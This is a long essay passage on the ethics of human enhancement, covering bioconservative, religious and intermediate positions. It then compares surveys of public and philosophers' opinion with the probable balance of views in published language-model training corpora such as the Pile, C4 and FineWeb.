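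The political theorist Francis Fukuyama worries that equal rights depend on a shared human nature, and that some people would lose their moral status once others had gone beyond it. Bostrom answers that Western societies have extended full moral status to women, men without property and people who are not white without taking it away from those who already had it, and that they could do the same for posthumans. He thinks dignity depends on what a being is and could become, not on its origin. A hunter-gatherer might already consider people today posthuman because they fly across oceans and live to eighty, but they have not lost their dignity.

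However, these extensions of rights corrected a mistake, because women had always had the capacities that men excluded them for supposedly lacking. Radically enhanced people really would have greater capacities than everyone else, and they might decide whose interests counted. Bostrom notes that people of very unequal ability already live together peacefully under the law. In his example, the tallest nine tenths of the population could in principle band together to enslave the shortest tenth, but they don't. This is reassuring about modest enhancement but less so about radical enhancement. Short people can vote, organise and understand what tall people are planning, whereas unenhanced people might not be able to understand the plans of far more capable minds.

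## Why do bioconservatives oppose it, and who stands in between?

Bioconservatives would object to radical enhancement even if it were safe and free for everyone, because they think people would lose something valuable. They have found it hard to say exactly what that is. Leon Kass, the best known of them, started from a feeling of repugnance.

### Repugnance

In 1997, a few months after Scottish scientists announced they had cloned a sheep, Kass argued for a ban on cloning human beings. Opponents of enhancement have often borrowed his argument. Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, starts from acts that horrify almost everyone, such as incest between a father and a consenting daughter, or eating human flesh. Most people condemn these acts without being able to fully explain why they are wrong. Kass concludes that revulsion can express a wisdom people can't put into words. In a later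 interview, reprinted in The Aquila Report's *The Meaning of the Gosnell Trial*, he said that feelings such as repugnance and anger contain "the germ of insight".

Critics call this the "yuck factor". BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* summarises their view that disgust evolved to protect people from dangers such as spiders, and that public policy should rest on reasons instead. The stronger objection to Kass is historical. Many white Americans once felt revulsion at marriages between black and white people and took it as proof that such marriages were wrong. Kass opposed IVF in the early 1970s, but few people now find it disturbing. He concedes that revulsion is not an argument and that people have calmly accepted things that once revolted them, though he doubts they were always right to do so.

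Like pain, repugnance can be a useful sign that something may be wrong, but it counts for less if nobody can find a cause. Enhancements also vary in how much repugnance they provoke. People who would recoil from a human clone might not recoil from a pill that doubled their memory or a friend who reached 150 in good health. Kass therefore needs reasons as well as a feeling, and he offers several against life extension.

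### Mortality and boredom

Kass defends mortality in *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, a First Things essay he adapted from a lecture in Jerusalem in 2000. He thinks it is good for each of us that even a full life has a limit, partly because a limit keeps people interested. He doubts that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more games, or that someone who had run Microsoft for a quarter of a century would know what to do with another fifteen years. He doesn't claim that anyone's death is a good event, and he sees no virtue in the death of a child or a young adult.

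Kass also thinks a limited lifespan makes people serious, because knowing that time is short drives them to attempt something worthwhile. He finds the lives of Homer's ageless gods shallow and frivolous. He suspects that people love beautiful things more deeply because they know that neither they nor the things will last. And he thinks immortals could not be noble, because only someone who can die can give up his life for others.

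Kass can find no principle for deciding when to stop extending life. People may say they want just a few more years, but almost anyone would accept ten more healthy years, and then ten more. Better health might even make death harder to bear. A widow whose husband died after a long illness can take comfort in the end of his suffering, but if everyone stayed fit until the last day, every death would come as a shock.

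Kass admits some exceptions. People who love learning would never run out of things to understand, and the best friendships seem able to keep growing. He calls such cases rare, but many people would count learning and friendship among their main reasons for going on living.

His argument also applies better to immortality than to a very long life, because people who stopped ageing would still die. A thirty-year-old in a rich country has very roughly a one in a thousand chance of dying within a year. If that risk never rose, people would live another 1,000 years on average, and half of them would die within about 690. They could still sacrifice their lives for others, and would give up more by doing so.

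They would lack a deadline they could see coming, which Kass thinks most people need. There is a little evidence against him. A twenty-year-old in early Victorian England could expect about forty more years and one today can expect about sixty, yet young adults do not seem to take life less seriously now. But twenty extra years is a small change compared with a thousand. Bioethics Today's *Living Forever as Leon Kass* complains more bluntly that Kass never explains why a technology that let people be human for longer would threaten their humanity.

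First Things' *Indefinite Longevity (or the Dilemma of Vampires)*, which is sympathetic to Kass, suggests why refusing the treatment might not be enough for people who agree with him. People accept death because they can't avoid it. If they could, they would have to choose to die to keep their love and work meaningful, and perhaps no one could do that. If so, the treatment would change life even for those who didn't want it. This would give Kass a reason to favour a ban, but a ban would make people die for the sake of benefits that many of them don't believe in.

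The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave a different argument in a 1973 essay on the tedium of immortality. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has taken an elixir and stayed 42 for three hundred years. Everything bores her, so she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams asks what could give such a person a reason to keep living. Some of her desires matter only if she will be alive anyway, such as wanting dinner so that she doesn't spend the evening hungry. Others, which he calls categorical desires, give her a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. If her character never changes, she will eventually have satisfied these desires or stopped caring about them. If it keeps changing, she may acquire new ones, but then it is unclear why she should care now about the survival of somebody so different.

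John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, replied to Williams in 1994 that people can enjoy some pleasures indefinitely. Climbing a mountain to prove that one can do it may be worthwhile only once, but people return to good food, music and sex all their lives without tiring of them if they leave some time in between. Gradual change is also less alarming than Williams suggests. A fifteen-year-old has good reason to want to reach seventy, even if by then she will care about very little that matters to her now.

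Williams's argument gives people little reason to refuse a longer life if they can choose to end it. He himself holds that death is a misfortune for anyone who still has categorical desires, and nobody knows whether those desires would run out after 90 years or 900.

### Giftedness and the drive to mastery

Boredom could be a problem only for the person who lives too long, but Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard who served on Kass's bioethics council, is more concerned with how enhancement would change the way people regard their talents and their children. *The Case Against Perfection* (Sandel, 2004) argues that our abilities are never wholly our own doing, however hard we work at them, and that we should appreciate them as gifts. Sandel is troubled by the "drive to mastery" he sees in enhancement, the ambition to remake nature, including human nature, to serve our purposes.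 He accepts medicine because he thinks healing helps natural capacities flourish rather than overriding them.

Sandel thinks parenthood teaches this best. *The Case against Perfection* contrasts children with friends and spouses, whom we choose at least partly because we find them attractive. Parents don't choose their children's qualities, and they love the child who arrives. If they began to choose them, Sandel fears they would come to see the child as a product of their will. He also fears that solidarity would weaken. Successful people who think of talent as luck have a reason to share what they earn with the less lucky. If parents could choose talents, the successful might feel that they owed nobody anything, and people might blame the parents of a disabled child instead of helping them.

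The journalist William Saletan predicted that once gene therapy was routine, the case against genetic engineering would sound as quaint as a case against running coaches (in a review quoted in No Left Turns' *Is there a case against the case against perfection?*, 2007). He also said he would choose freedom and responsibility over fate and blamelessness.

A more damaging criticism came from Kass, whom readers might expect to agree with Sandel. In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, Kass (2003) points out that nature also gives people cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Knowing that something is a gift is therefore not enough to decide whether to accept, improve or fight it. Sandel also needs an account of which parts of human life are good.

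Kass proposes looking at the means of enhancement as well. When people improve through practice, they can understand how their efforts changed them, whereas a drug works on them in a way they do not experience or understand. This seems right about a runner who takes steroids, but it is less convincing about a child whose memory was improved by editing, because the child would still have to study to know anything.

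Sandel's argument is also about an attitude, and parents could edit an embryo without having that attitude. They might choose a better memory for their child as calmly as they would choose a good school, and love whoever was born. Sandel accepts the comparison with schooling but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks ambitious parents who fill every afternoon with lessons already show the same fault. His view is consistent and gives parents a good reason to examine their motives, but it is a weak reason for a ban, since piano lessons are allowed even though some parents are domineering about them.

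### The designed child

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more interested in the child's position than in the parents' motives. In *The Future of Human Nature*, which appeared in German in 2001, he argues roughly as follows:

1. To live as free and equal members of a community, people must be able to see themselves as the authors of their own lives.
2. Children can argue with the expectations their parents express in raising them, and can eventually reject them.
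3. They can't argue with expectations that their parents have built into their genes.
4. So a child whose parents chose its talents would be living partly by someone else's plan, and could never be on equal terms with the people who made the plan.

Habermas allows editing that prevents severe disease, because parents can reasonably assume the child would agree to it. He does not think they can assume the same about editing for musical talent.

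A writer on Religion Online makes a similar complaint. The writer argues that growing up consists largely of rebelling against one's parents' plans, but nobody can rebel against the proteins in their own cells, whereas a patient who dislikes Prozac can stop taking it.

The obvious reply is that nobody chooses their own genes. A child who inherits perfect pitch by chance can no more give it up than a child whose parents selected it. Habermas answers that children can accept a trait they got by chance, but if their parents chose it, they have to live with knowing that their parents wanted something from it. He is right that this could be a burden, but parents also shape their children irreversibly through upbringing. Children don't choose their first language, and a girl who has trained as a gymnast since she was four can't redo those years.

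Habermas's objection is strongest against editing for narrow talents and weakest against editing for general ones. Parents who design a child to be a concert pianist have made a plan for its life. A better memory would be as useful to a carpenter as to a lawyer, and it would give a child who wanted to abandon its parents' plans more ways to do so. Genes also influence what people do but do not dictate it, so even the designed pianist could refuse to practise. Parents who could have edited an embryo but decided against it would also have made a choice for the child, who could resent them for it. The objection therefore counts against some uses of germline editing, but it does not apply to adults who enhance themselves.

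### Equal rights and biological classes

According to The Believer, Francis Fukuyama, who served on the same council as Kass and Sandel, fears for equal rights because he thinks genetic enhancement will destroy human nature. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he defines human nature as the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of the species and come from genes rather than the environment. He thinks something essential remains when one ignores people's differences in looks, skin colour and intelligence. He calls it Factor X and believes it entitles every human being to equal respect. Factor X is the combination of human capacities such as reason and emotion, so someone who re-engineered one of them might damage the whole without realising it.

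It is hard to say who has Factor X. Some people with severe brain damage lack the typical human capacities for reason and language but still have rights. If they have Factor X, it can't depend on those capacities, and altering the capacities would not obviously remove it. If they lack Factor X, it isn't the basis of their rights.

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan offers a different account of equality, in which moral status depends on reaching a threshold. Anyone who can think about how to act, and answer to other people for it, counts fully as a person. Being much better at this does not make anyone count for more, just as courts don't give geniuses extra rights. This account would protect unenhanced people in principle. Fukuyama's theory of rights fails, but his political worry remains, because enhanced people could still announce a higher threshold.

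The worry is worse if only some people can pay. In 1997 the Princeton geneticist Lee Silver imagined a future America in which a genetically enriched upper class and a lower class of "naturals" eventually become separate species. Kass asked in his First Things essay whether it would be the ultimate injustice to divide the world into mortals and immortals. He thought it naive to expect cheaper technology to solve the problem.

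Whether classes would form depends on how quickly the advantage spreads. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose enhancement widens the gap between two groups by 5 IQ points every generation, while marriage between the groups closes a fixed fraction *m* of the existing gap. The gap then approaches 5/*m*. If marriage closes half the gap each generation, the groups will never be more than 10 points apart. If it closes only a tenth, the gap approaches 50 points, more than three standard deviations. Rich people already tend to marry each other, and they might do so more to preserve enhancements they had paid for.

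Embryo editing would need both genome reading and IVF. Optimists can point out that the cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 in the early 2020s, but IVF still costs American patients well over $10,000 a cycle almost fifty years after the first IVF birth. Governments could pay for embryo editing, as some already pay for IVF, and Buchanan thinks they would have a reason to, because everyone gains when their neighbours are healthier and more productive.

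A ban would also prevent the inequality if it worked everywhere, but the rich could travel to any country without one. Inequality is therefore a serious objection to selling enhancements on an open market, but it is no reason to refuse an enhancement that everyone could have.

### Catholic teaching

Fukuyama looked for the basis of equality in human biology, while the Catholic Church looks for it in God. The Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education set out the Church's view in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial intelligence. According to the note, a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God, not from skills or success, and remains intact in an unborn child or an unconscious patient. If so, greater ability could not give enhanced people more dignity than anyone else. The note discusses enhancement only in passing,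 mentioning the hope that AI might contribute to "super-longevity" and the fear that such changes could eclipse the human person.

The Vatican responded directly to transhumanism a year later, in the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). The commission is a group of theologians that advises the Church's doctrinal office. Its members approved the text unanimously, and Pope Leo XIV agreed to its publication. The commission welcomes what biotechnology has done for health and says that people should not resign themselves to every limitation. It says enhancement should balance what is technically possible with what is "humanly sensible", a test that leaves a great deal to judgement.

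Their first criticism is that transhumanists start from a low opinion of human life as it is. The International Theological Commission asks whether resentment of real life is a good starting point for progress, and objects to treating the body as an obstacle or as raw material. It compares this attitude to Gnosticism, an ancient religious outlook that sought to escape the body and the material world. The Commission also fears that people would accept each other only if they became more perfect, and that a "superior" humanity would leave behind a primitive one, though nobody could say who should decide which group each person belonged to.

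Disability is important to the commission's argument. Its members do not think God directly wills congenital disabilities, but they hold that dependence and vulnerability are part of every human life, and that a disability can become an occasion for good, wisdom and beauty. As Christians, they also hope for more than an ordinary lifespan, namely eternal life in a resurrected body. They object that transhumanists want to manufacture something that people can only receive from God.

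Transhumanists can answer that wanting to improve is no sign of resentment. A woman who learns Greek at sixty doesn't despise her earlier self. The commission exempts the struggle against unjust conditions from its criticism, and transhumanists think the struggle against ageing should be exempt too. People who don't believe in God have no reason to regard the body as his gift, so for them the argument has the same difficulty as Sandel's. Even a Christian could favour enhancement. The two Vatican offices describe scientific work as part of a collaboration with God "in perfecting the visible creation", and such a Christian might say that this creation includes the human body. The fear of a divided humanity needs no religious premise, and it is as strong here as in Silver's version.

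Earlier Catholic teaching made two separate objections to germline editing. A summary of the Vatican's 2008 instruction on bioethics, *Dignitatis Personae*, quotes both. The first is that editing is wrong "in the present state of research" because its risks are not yet fully controllable. The second is that trying to improve the gene pool would promote a "eugenic mentality" and stigmatise people who lack the favoured qualities. Better tools could remove the first objection but not the second. The Church also rejects IVF, which every present method of embryo editing requires.

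### Positions in between

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects the radical kind, a view he set out in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013). He doesn't object to raising people's abilities towards the top of the human range, or a little beyond it. He objects to going much further because he thinks the value of many experiences depends on the kind of being who has them. An amateur runner enjoys watching a great marathon partly because she can imagine doing what the winner does. She doesn't get that pleasure from watching cars, though they go much faster. Agar thinks radically enhanced people would similarly lose touch with human achievements and relationships, including those in their own past.

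He accepts that people need enormous calculating power for science and industry, but says they can get it from computers without putting it in their heads. This is a good reply to anyone who favours radical cognitive enhancement for the sake of new cures, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to understand the science herself.

Agar's critics say that enhanced people would have new pleasures to replace the old ones, just as adults don't miss the games they enjoyed at six. Agar can reply that being content afterwards proves little. A drug that made a mother indifferent to her children might leave her perfectly content, but she would still have good reason not to take it. Growing up is the better comparison if the enhanced person gains more than she loses, but Agar and his critics disagree about how to measure the gains and losses. Agar also can't say exactly where moderate enhancement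 ends, but this is a minor problem because he thinks the losses grow gradually as people move away from the human range.

Buchanan is closer to the transhumanists but not quite one of them. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), he argues that people have been enhancing themselves throughout history. Writing extended human memory, and farming and science let people live in ways their ancestors could not have imagined. He sees no reason to treat biological methods as a special moral category. He also rejects the idea that evolution is a master engineer whose work people should hesitate to touch, for much the same reasons as Bostrom and Ord. But he sees himself as opposing the opponents of enhancement, not as recommending enhancement in general, and he wants people to judge each proposal by its risks and benefits. His comparison with writing is persuasive about modest changes, but writing left human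 bodies and lifespans much as they were, so it is weak evidence about people who live for a thousand years.

Some philosophers think bioconservatives' own values should lead them to welcome certain enhancements. In 2008 Savulescu and Anders Sandberg suggested that drugs acting on the brain chemistry of attachment might one day help married couples stay together, a goal few conservatives oppose. A drug that made people more patient or generous could strengthen the solidarity that Sandel wants to protect. He and Kass might still dislike the means, but they would have to explain why a marriage that survived with a drug's help was worse than a divorce.

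John Danaher, an Irish philosopher, extended this reasoning in 2016. He started from the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something slightly better. A curator, for example, wouldn't let a painter scrape down a Vermeer to reuse the canvas for a slightly better picture. Danaher argues that machines already threaten things people value in their present lives, such as meaningful work. If everyone else's tools keep improving, people may need to enhance themselves to keep those things. A conservative could answer that it would be better to restrain the machines, but Danaher's argument still shows that valuing what exists doesn't automatically lead to opposing enhancement.

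Cohen's principle is also the clearest secular statement of what bioconservatives want to defend. It protects only existing things that are valuable, which cancer is not, so it avoids Kass's objection to Sandel. But it gives those things only some extra weight, so it would not be enough to rule out a longer life if that life were far better than the present one.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

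Sandel observes in *What's Wrong with Enhancement* that safety is the most familiar objection people raise when they try to explain their unease about enhancement. Research can answer that objection, as well as objections about unequal access. Scientists can find out whether a gene-editing method damages chromosomes, and economists can track who buys a treatment and how fast its price falls. Almost everyone in the dispute agrees that poisoning patients or creating a hereditary underclass would be bad, so they differ mainly in what they expect to happen. Evidence that an enhancement was safe and widely available would settle these disagreements.

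Some claims that seem philosophical are also partly predictions. Kass and Williams predict that very long lives would become dull or aimless, and Sandel predicts that parents who selected their children's traits would love them less freely. Psychologists could in principle test these predictions, but the evidence would come slowly and only from people who had already taken the risk. No one has yet lived to 300, and an edit that looked harmless in a child might do damage two generations later. Kass says people cannot try conquering death for a while and then decide whether they like the results, and the same is largely true of germline editing.

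Other disagreements would remain whatever the results. Even if edited children turned out healthy, affectionate and glad of their abilities, Habermas would still object that someone else had designed them, and the theologians would still object to treating the body as material. Agar would still think that people had given up human goods for goods of another kind. These critics disagree with transhumanists about whether a life within roughly the present limits has a worth that more years or more intelligence could not replace. Transhumanists rely on a value judgement too, since no experiment could show that it is good to go on gaining abilities without limit.

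Argument can still change people's minds about such things. The reversal test, for instance, is meant to show someone that two of their judgements conflict. But a person can follow every step of the argument, know all the facts, and still prefer a world in which people live to about ninety and then make room for their grandchildren.

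## Does the training text mirror what people think about enhancement?

In 2013 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked roughly 2,000 adults in the United States how long they would like to live, and the median answer was 90 years. When it asked whether they would want treatments that let the average person live to at least 120, 56% said no and 38% said yes.

Language models learn from writing, and most people never write anything about living to 120. If the people who do write about it hold unusual views, a model could pick up conclusions that the public rejects. Pollsters have measured public opinion fairly well in a few countries, but nobody seems to have published a count of how much of the training text favors or opposes enhancement, which we would need to compare the two.

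### American views on edited babies and brain chips

Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, published in March 2022, is the most detailed survey of American opinion on human enhancement. In November 2021, the Center asked 10,260 adults to imagine that doctors could change the DNA of embryos to greatly reduce a baby's lifetime risk of serious disease. Thirty per cent thought widespread use would be good for society, 30% thought it would be bad, and 39% were not sure. When asked about their own baby, 48% said they would want the editing and 49% said they would not.

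Respondents were much less keen on surgically implanted brain chips that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Only 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, while 56% thought it would be bad, and 78% would not want a chip themselves. But 77% favoured implants that would help paralysed people move.

Much of this hostility may be toward the chip rather than faster thinking. The Center also asked about several goals without mentioning any method, and 47% said they would be excited if some people could process information far more quickly and accurately, which is what the chip was meant to let them do. Being excited by an idea is different from thinking it good for society, so the gap between 47% and 13% is only a rough guide. But 59% said the chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off.

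Americans responded similarly to life extension. When asked about slowing ageing so that the average person would live decades longer, 41% were excited, 29% were concerned and 30% were equally excited and concerned. This suggests that most Americans do not object to the goal itself, as a committed bioconservative would.

People who write about gene editing have heard of it, so it matters whether people who know about it think differently from those who don't. Only 8% of respondents had heard or read a lot about editing babies' genes to prevent disease, while 47% had heard a little and 44% had heard nothing. Among those who had heard nothing, 23% called it a good idea for society, 28% called it a bad one, and 49% were unsure. Among those Pew Research Center describes as "more familiar" with the idea, 43% called it good and 31% called it bad.

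These figures fit the overall result only if "more familiar" means the 8% who had heard a lot. Since 30% of all respondents called it a good idea, the share among the 55% who had heard at least a little must be about (30 − 0.44 × 23) ÷ 0.55, or 36%. The same calculation gives about 32% who thought it a bad idea and 32% who were unsure. People who had heard about gene editing were therefore more likely to have an opinion, and more likely to have a favourable one. But people who like the idea may read more about it, so this doesn't show that reading about it wins people over.

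Support for editing babies' genes falls sharply when the purpose is not medical. In an earlier survey of 2,537 adults described in Pew Research Center's *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies* (2018), 72% said it was appropriate to change an unborn baby's genes to treat a serious disease it would have at birth, and 60% said the same about reducing its lifetime risk of disease. Only 19% thought it appropriate to make a baby more intelligent, while 80% said this would take technology too far. Neergaard, in *Most Americans support gene editing to protect babies, poll finds*, reported a similar division in an Associated Press poll a month after He Jiankui announced the birth of his edited twins.

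The wording of a question can change the result a great deal. Support for gene editing to reduce lifetime disease risk was 60% in 2018 and 30% in 2021, but these figures don't show that support halved. The 2018 question asked people to choose between "appropriate" and "too far", while the 2021 question asked about widespread use and let people say they were not sure.

Biopolitical Times' *What Does "the Public" Think About Heritable Genome Editing?* criticises the later questions for implying that the editing would be precise and successful, and for treating "serious diseases" as an agreed category. Biopolitical Times belongs to the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing, but the criticism is fair if the aim is to predict how people would vote on a real and imperfect technology. The assumption that the editing works is an advantage, however, for distinguishing transhumanists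 from bioconservatives.

Newer figures come from *U.S. Public Attitudes on Human Gene Editing* (2026), for which Renner, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 2,517 adults online in October 2025. They told respondents that germline editing could treat diseases and also enhance human traits. About 45% then agreed that editing the germline is wrong regardless of the potential benefits, 32% disagreed, and 23% did neither. Nearly 48% agreed that humanity should not have the power to do it. Only 29% thought humanity had a moral obligation to take advantage of it.

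Respondents could expect gene editing to work and still dislike it. Two thirds agreed that it would allow humanity to push beyond its current limits, and 60% agreed that it would cross boundaries that should never be crossed. These shares add up to about 126%, so at least a quarter of the sample must have agreed with both statements. These respondents apparently didn't see going beyond human limits as a reason to favor gene editing.

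An experiment with a nationally representative sample of 5,556 Americans separated dislike of enhancement from fear of side effects. Researchers described imaginary technologies to participants and randomly varied the benefit, the risk, and whether the purpose was to restore an ability or enhance it. About 53% said they would use the technology they read about. Describing it as enhancement lowered that share by about five percentage points, roughly as much as severe side effects did. About 28% would not use it however large the benefit, and the enhancement label explained these refusals far better than the risk did. That 28% is probably the nearest thing to an estimate of how many Americans have bioconservative instincts, though someone can refuse an enhancement without wanting to stop others from having it.

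### Other countries

European polls suggest that many people accept embryo editing for medical reasons. Ipsos surveyed 8,688 people aged 16 to 75 in Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy in February 2026 for Progress Educational Trust's *Fertility, Embryo Research and Genome Editing* (2026). The trust is a British charity that wants more choices for people affected by infertility or genetic conditions. Each of the three uses of embryo editing in the survey had more supporters than opponents. The most popular was editing embryos for a pregnancy to help eliminate a severe or life-threatening condition. A majority supported this in every country except Italy, although it is illegal in all four.

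There is less evidence about attitudes to enhancement outside the United States, but Singapore provides a useful comparison. In *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*, Haining, Toh and colleagues (2025) adapted questions from an American survey and put them to 1,438 Singaporeans in October 2023. They randomly assigned respondents to consider embryo selection, gene editing or a course to prepare for university entrance exams. Those assigned to embryo selection or gene editing read that the service was safe and could affect both medical and non-medical traits.

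Among people who considered gene editing, 32% of Singaporeans and 19% of Americans called it morally acceptable. But similar shares called it morally wrong (31% in Singapore and 29% in the United States), and 22% in each country said it was not a moral issue. The main difference was that 15% of Singaporeans were unsure, compared with 30% of Americans. Counting only those who approve may therefore make the American public look more opposed to gene editing than it is.

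Haining and colleagues then asked people to imagine that the service was free and would raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 university from 3% to 5%. In Singapore, 47% said they were more than 50% likely to use gene editing for this, compared with 28% in the United States. For embryo selection, the figures were 58% and 38%. The researchers suggest that Singapore's emphasis on education explains some of the gap. They also acknowledge that young Chinese people were over-represented on their English-speaking panel, and that weighting could only partly correct this. Julian Savulescu, who argues that parents should select the child with the best expected life, is a co-author.

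The widest comparison comes from SIENNA, a European research project on the ethics of new technologies. In 2019 it surveyed 1,000 people by telephone in each of 11 countries, including Brazil, South Africa and South Korea. SIENNA's *Public views of human enhancement technologies in 11 EU and non-EU countries* covers technologies that would make people more intelligent, let them choose an emotion, or let them live to 120. Jeanne Calment lived slightly longer than that, so reaching 120 would not be radical for one person, but it would be an enormous change if it became normal.

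SIENNA's companion survey on genetics, reported in *Public views on genetics, genomics and gene editing* (2020), found that most respondents in every country had at least heard of gene editing in humans. On average, 79% expected parents to feel pressure to have their unborn babies genetically tested if testing became more common. Many respondents evidently share American bioethicists' worry that free choice might turn into an obligation.

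### Religion

In these surveys, religious people tend to be more cautious about enhancement. In 2021, Pew Research Center measured religious commitment by how often people prayed and attended services, and how important religion was to them. Among the most committed, 46% thought editing babies' genes to prevent disease would be bad for society and 14% thought it would be good, compared with 20% and 43% among the least committed. Eighty-one per cent of the most committed said that widespread use of brain chips would be meddling with nature. Half of the least committed said the same, so religion can't be the only reason for this objection.

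The pattern also appears in Singapore, where Haining and colleagues found that 49% of people with a religion considered gene editing morally acceptable or not a moral issue, compared with 68% of people without one. Malay respondents, most of whom are Muslim, put their likelihood of using embryo selection at 70% on average, but their likelihood of using gene editing at only 35%. The researchers suggest that Islamic teaching against altering God's creation could explain the difference, since selection doesn't alter an embryo.

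Official religious teaching is an unreliable guide to what believers think. The Catholic Church rejects IVF and has condemned germline editing, yet in the survey by Renner and colleagues, 38% of American Catholics expected gene editing to bring society little or no benefit, close to the 39% of all respondents. The figure was 48% among other Christians and 21% among atheists and agnostics. A model trained on Vatican documents but not on Catholics' survey answers could misrepresent Catholic opinion.

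### Philosophers are more permissive

Professional philosophers write a large part of the explicit argument about enhancement, and their opinions differ from the public's. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited to take the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 1,785 completed it. On human genetic engineering, 64% accepted or leaned towards "permissible", about 20% accepted or leaned towards "impermissible", and the rest gave another answer.

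In the same survey, about 45% of philosophers said they would choose immortality or leaned that way, and 41% said no. On mind uploading, 54% thought that replacing a person's brain with a digital copy would kill them, while 28% thought the person would survive. Philosophers are therefore far from uniformly transhumanist. The same person could think genetic engineering is permissible, refuse immortality and regard uploading as death.

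The genetic question was very short and didn't distinguish preventing cystic fibrosis from raising intelligence. Calling something permissible also doesn't mean recommending it. Only about 1,060 philosophers answered the question, and many of them had volunteered to answer more than the required questions. The sample was also unusual in that almost half were American citizens, about three quarters were men, and only 19% leaned towards belief in God. Researchers have since put the PhilPapers questions to language models.

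Even so, philosophers seem considerably more willing to allow genetic engineering than Americans in general. Training text that came only from philosophy departments would probably contain more permissive views than the public holds, but the actual training text comes from many other places too.

### Who writes about enhancement

Bioethics papers include some of the best arguments on both sides, and bioethicists often spend pages setting out views they reject. Bostrom's fable of the dragon is an extreme case, because the king's adviser speaks largely in Kass's words. A model trained to predict the adviser's speech would learn to write like a bioconservative from a transhumanist's story. Philosophy journals probably lean towards permitting enhancement, as the survey of philosophers suggests. Reports by professional bodies and government committees are usually more cautious, because they advise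 on what doctors should do with existing methods.

News reports have probably leaned towards caution on germline editing since 2018, when He Jiankui's experiment led to the birth of two gene-edited children and caused a scandal. But reports on the dangers of CRISPR may not cover whether people should enhance themselves once it is safe. Reporting on brain implants is often more hopeful, because it follows paralysed patients who regain the ability to communicate. SIENNA compared academic and popular media debates about enhancement in 11 countries to map the ethical issues rather than resolve them.

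Religious documents mostly oppose radical enhancement, though some theologians defend it. Brent Waters stresses that humans are creatures themselves, and that God put them in charge of creation without letting them reshape it however they like. Theologians who see people as "co-creators" helping to complete God's work tend to be more open to enhancement. Ronald Cole-Turner goes further and suggests that technology might have a part in God's transformation of humanity.

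Futurist forums and newsletters lean the other way. The group that organised the 2025 meeting on reproductive technology in Berkeley says it aims to "unlock the promise of safe, accessible, and powerful" genetic engineering. According to Undark, it later posted videos of the talks on YouTube. In one, the physicist Stephen Hsu predicted that historians would remember the meeting when they studied how humans took control of their own evolution. The audience was small, but anyone can now watch the talk or write about it. A small group can have a large effect on the written record if its members publish a lot.

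Fiction is harder to classify. Many famous stories about enhancement are warnings, partly because a plot needs something to go wrong. The struldbruggs in Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* live forever but keep growing older and more miserable. The 1997 film *Gattaca* shows a society that gives the best jobs to people with selected genes. But Iain M. Banks's Culture novels describe a civilisation whose people live for centuries and mostly enjoy it, and many superhero stories make enhanced strength look admirable without arguing for it. Someone labelling *Gattaca* would have to decide whether it condemns genetic selection or only the discrimination that follows.

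Much of the relevant text takes a side without arguing for it. A laboratory paper that reports longer-lived mice usually assumes that slower ageing would be good, and an advertisement for a memory supplement assumes that people want better memories. A search for the word "transhumanism" could miss both, but a model could learn from them that longer life and sharper thinking are desirable.

"Not sure" is the public's most common answer to some survey questions about enhancement, but it is almost absent from this writing because people rarely publish essays to say they have no opinion. In 2021, 39% of Americans weren't sure whether editing babies' genes to protect them from disease would be good for society. Some people who do have opinions keep them to themselves. Renner and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a party where most of the group disagreed with them about gene editing. On a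 ten-point scale, 17% said they would be very willing to speak up and about 10% said they would not be willing at all.

### What the published corpora contain

Developers of the best-known commercial models do not publish their training text, so researchers have to study text collections that other groups have released or described. One of the best documented is the Pile, which the research group EleutherAI released at the end of 2020. It contains 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, including web pages, medical papers, books, computer code and court opinions.

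One of the 22 sources is a collection of philosophy papers from PhilPapers, the same organisation that surveyed the philosophers. It makes up only about 0.3% of the Pile, and most of the papers have nothing to do with enhancement. EleutherAI recommended using this part twice for each pass through the ordinary web pages, which raised its share of training to 0.38%. The share for PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, was about 14%. Training on the Pile would therefore involve much more text by laboratory researchers who study ageing than by people who debate whether to end it.

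C4 is a collection of English web pages that Google made from a 2019 crawl. Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that about half of the pages whose server location they could identify came from the United States. India has a very large number of English speakers but had only a few per cent as many pages as the United States. A corpus like this is likely to contain far more American arguments than Singaporean ones, and people in the two countries answer the same questions about embryos differently.

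In 2023 the *Washington Post* and the Allen Institute for AI ranked the websites in C4 by the amount of text they supplied. Google's patent site came first and Wikipedia second, and five of the top ten were news outlets. Of the 20 largest religious sites, 14 were Christian. These rankings show where the text came from but not what views of enhancement it contained, since the same newspaper can publish both Kass, who opposes enhancement, and Savulescu, who supports it.

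Filtering can also change the balance of views. C4's makers removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene or sexual terms. The list included "sex" and "semen", so the filter would have removed many frank discussions of fertility treatment, including pages about choosing a baby's sex. The filter was not intended to affect the debate over embryo selection, and nobody knows whether it removed more pages supporting the practice or more opposing it.

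Newer corpora are much larger, and their makers select text more deliberately. Dolma, which the Allen Institute for AI released for its open OLMo models, has about three trillion tokens and includes academic papers and Reddit posts as well as web pages. Hugging Face's FineWeb has about 15 trillion tokens from the web. Its makers also produced FineWeb-Edu by keeping only pages that a program rated as educational, which left less than a tenth of the text. This probably removed a lot of supplement advertising and kept a lot of lecture notes. If lecturers and advertisers tend to have different views on enhancement, the filter would unintentionally change the balance of views in the text.

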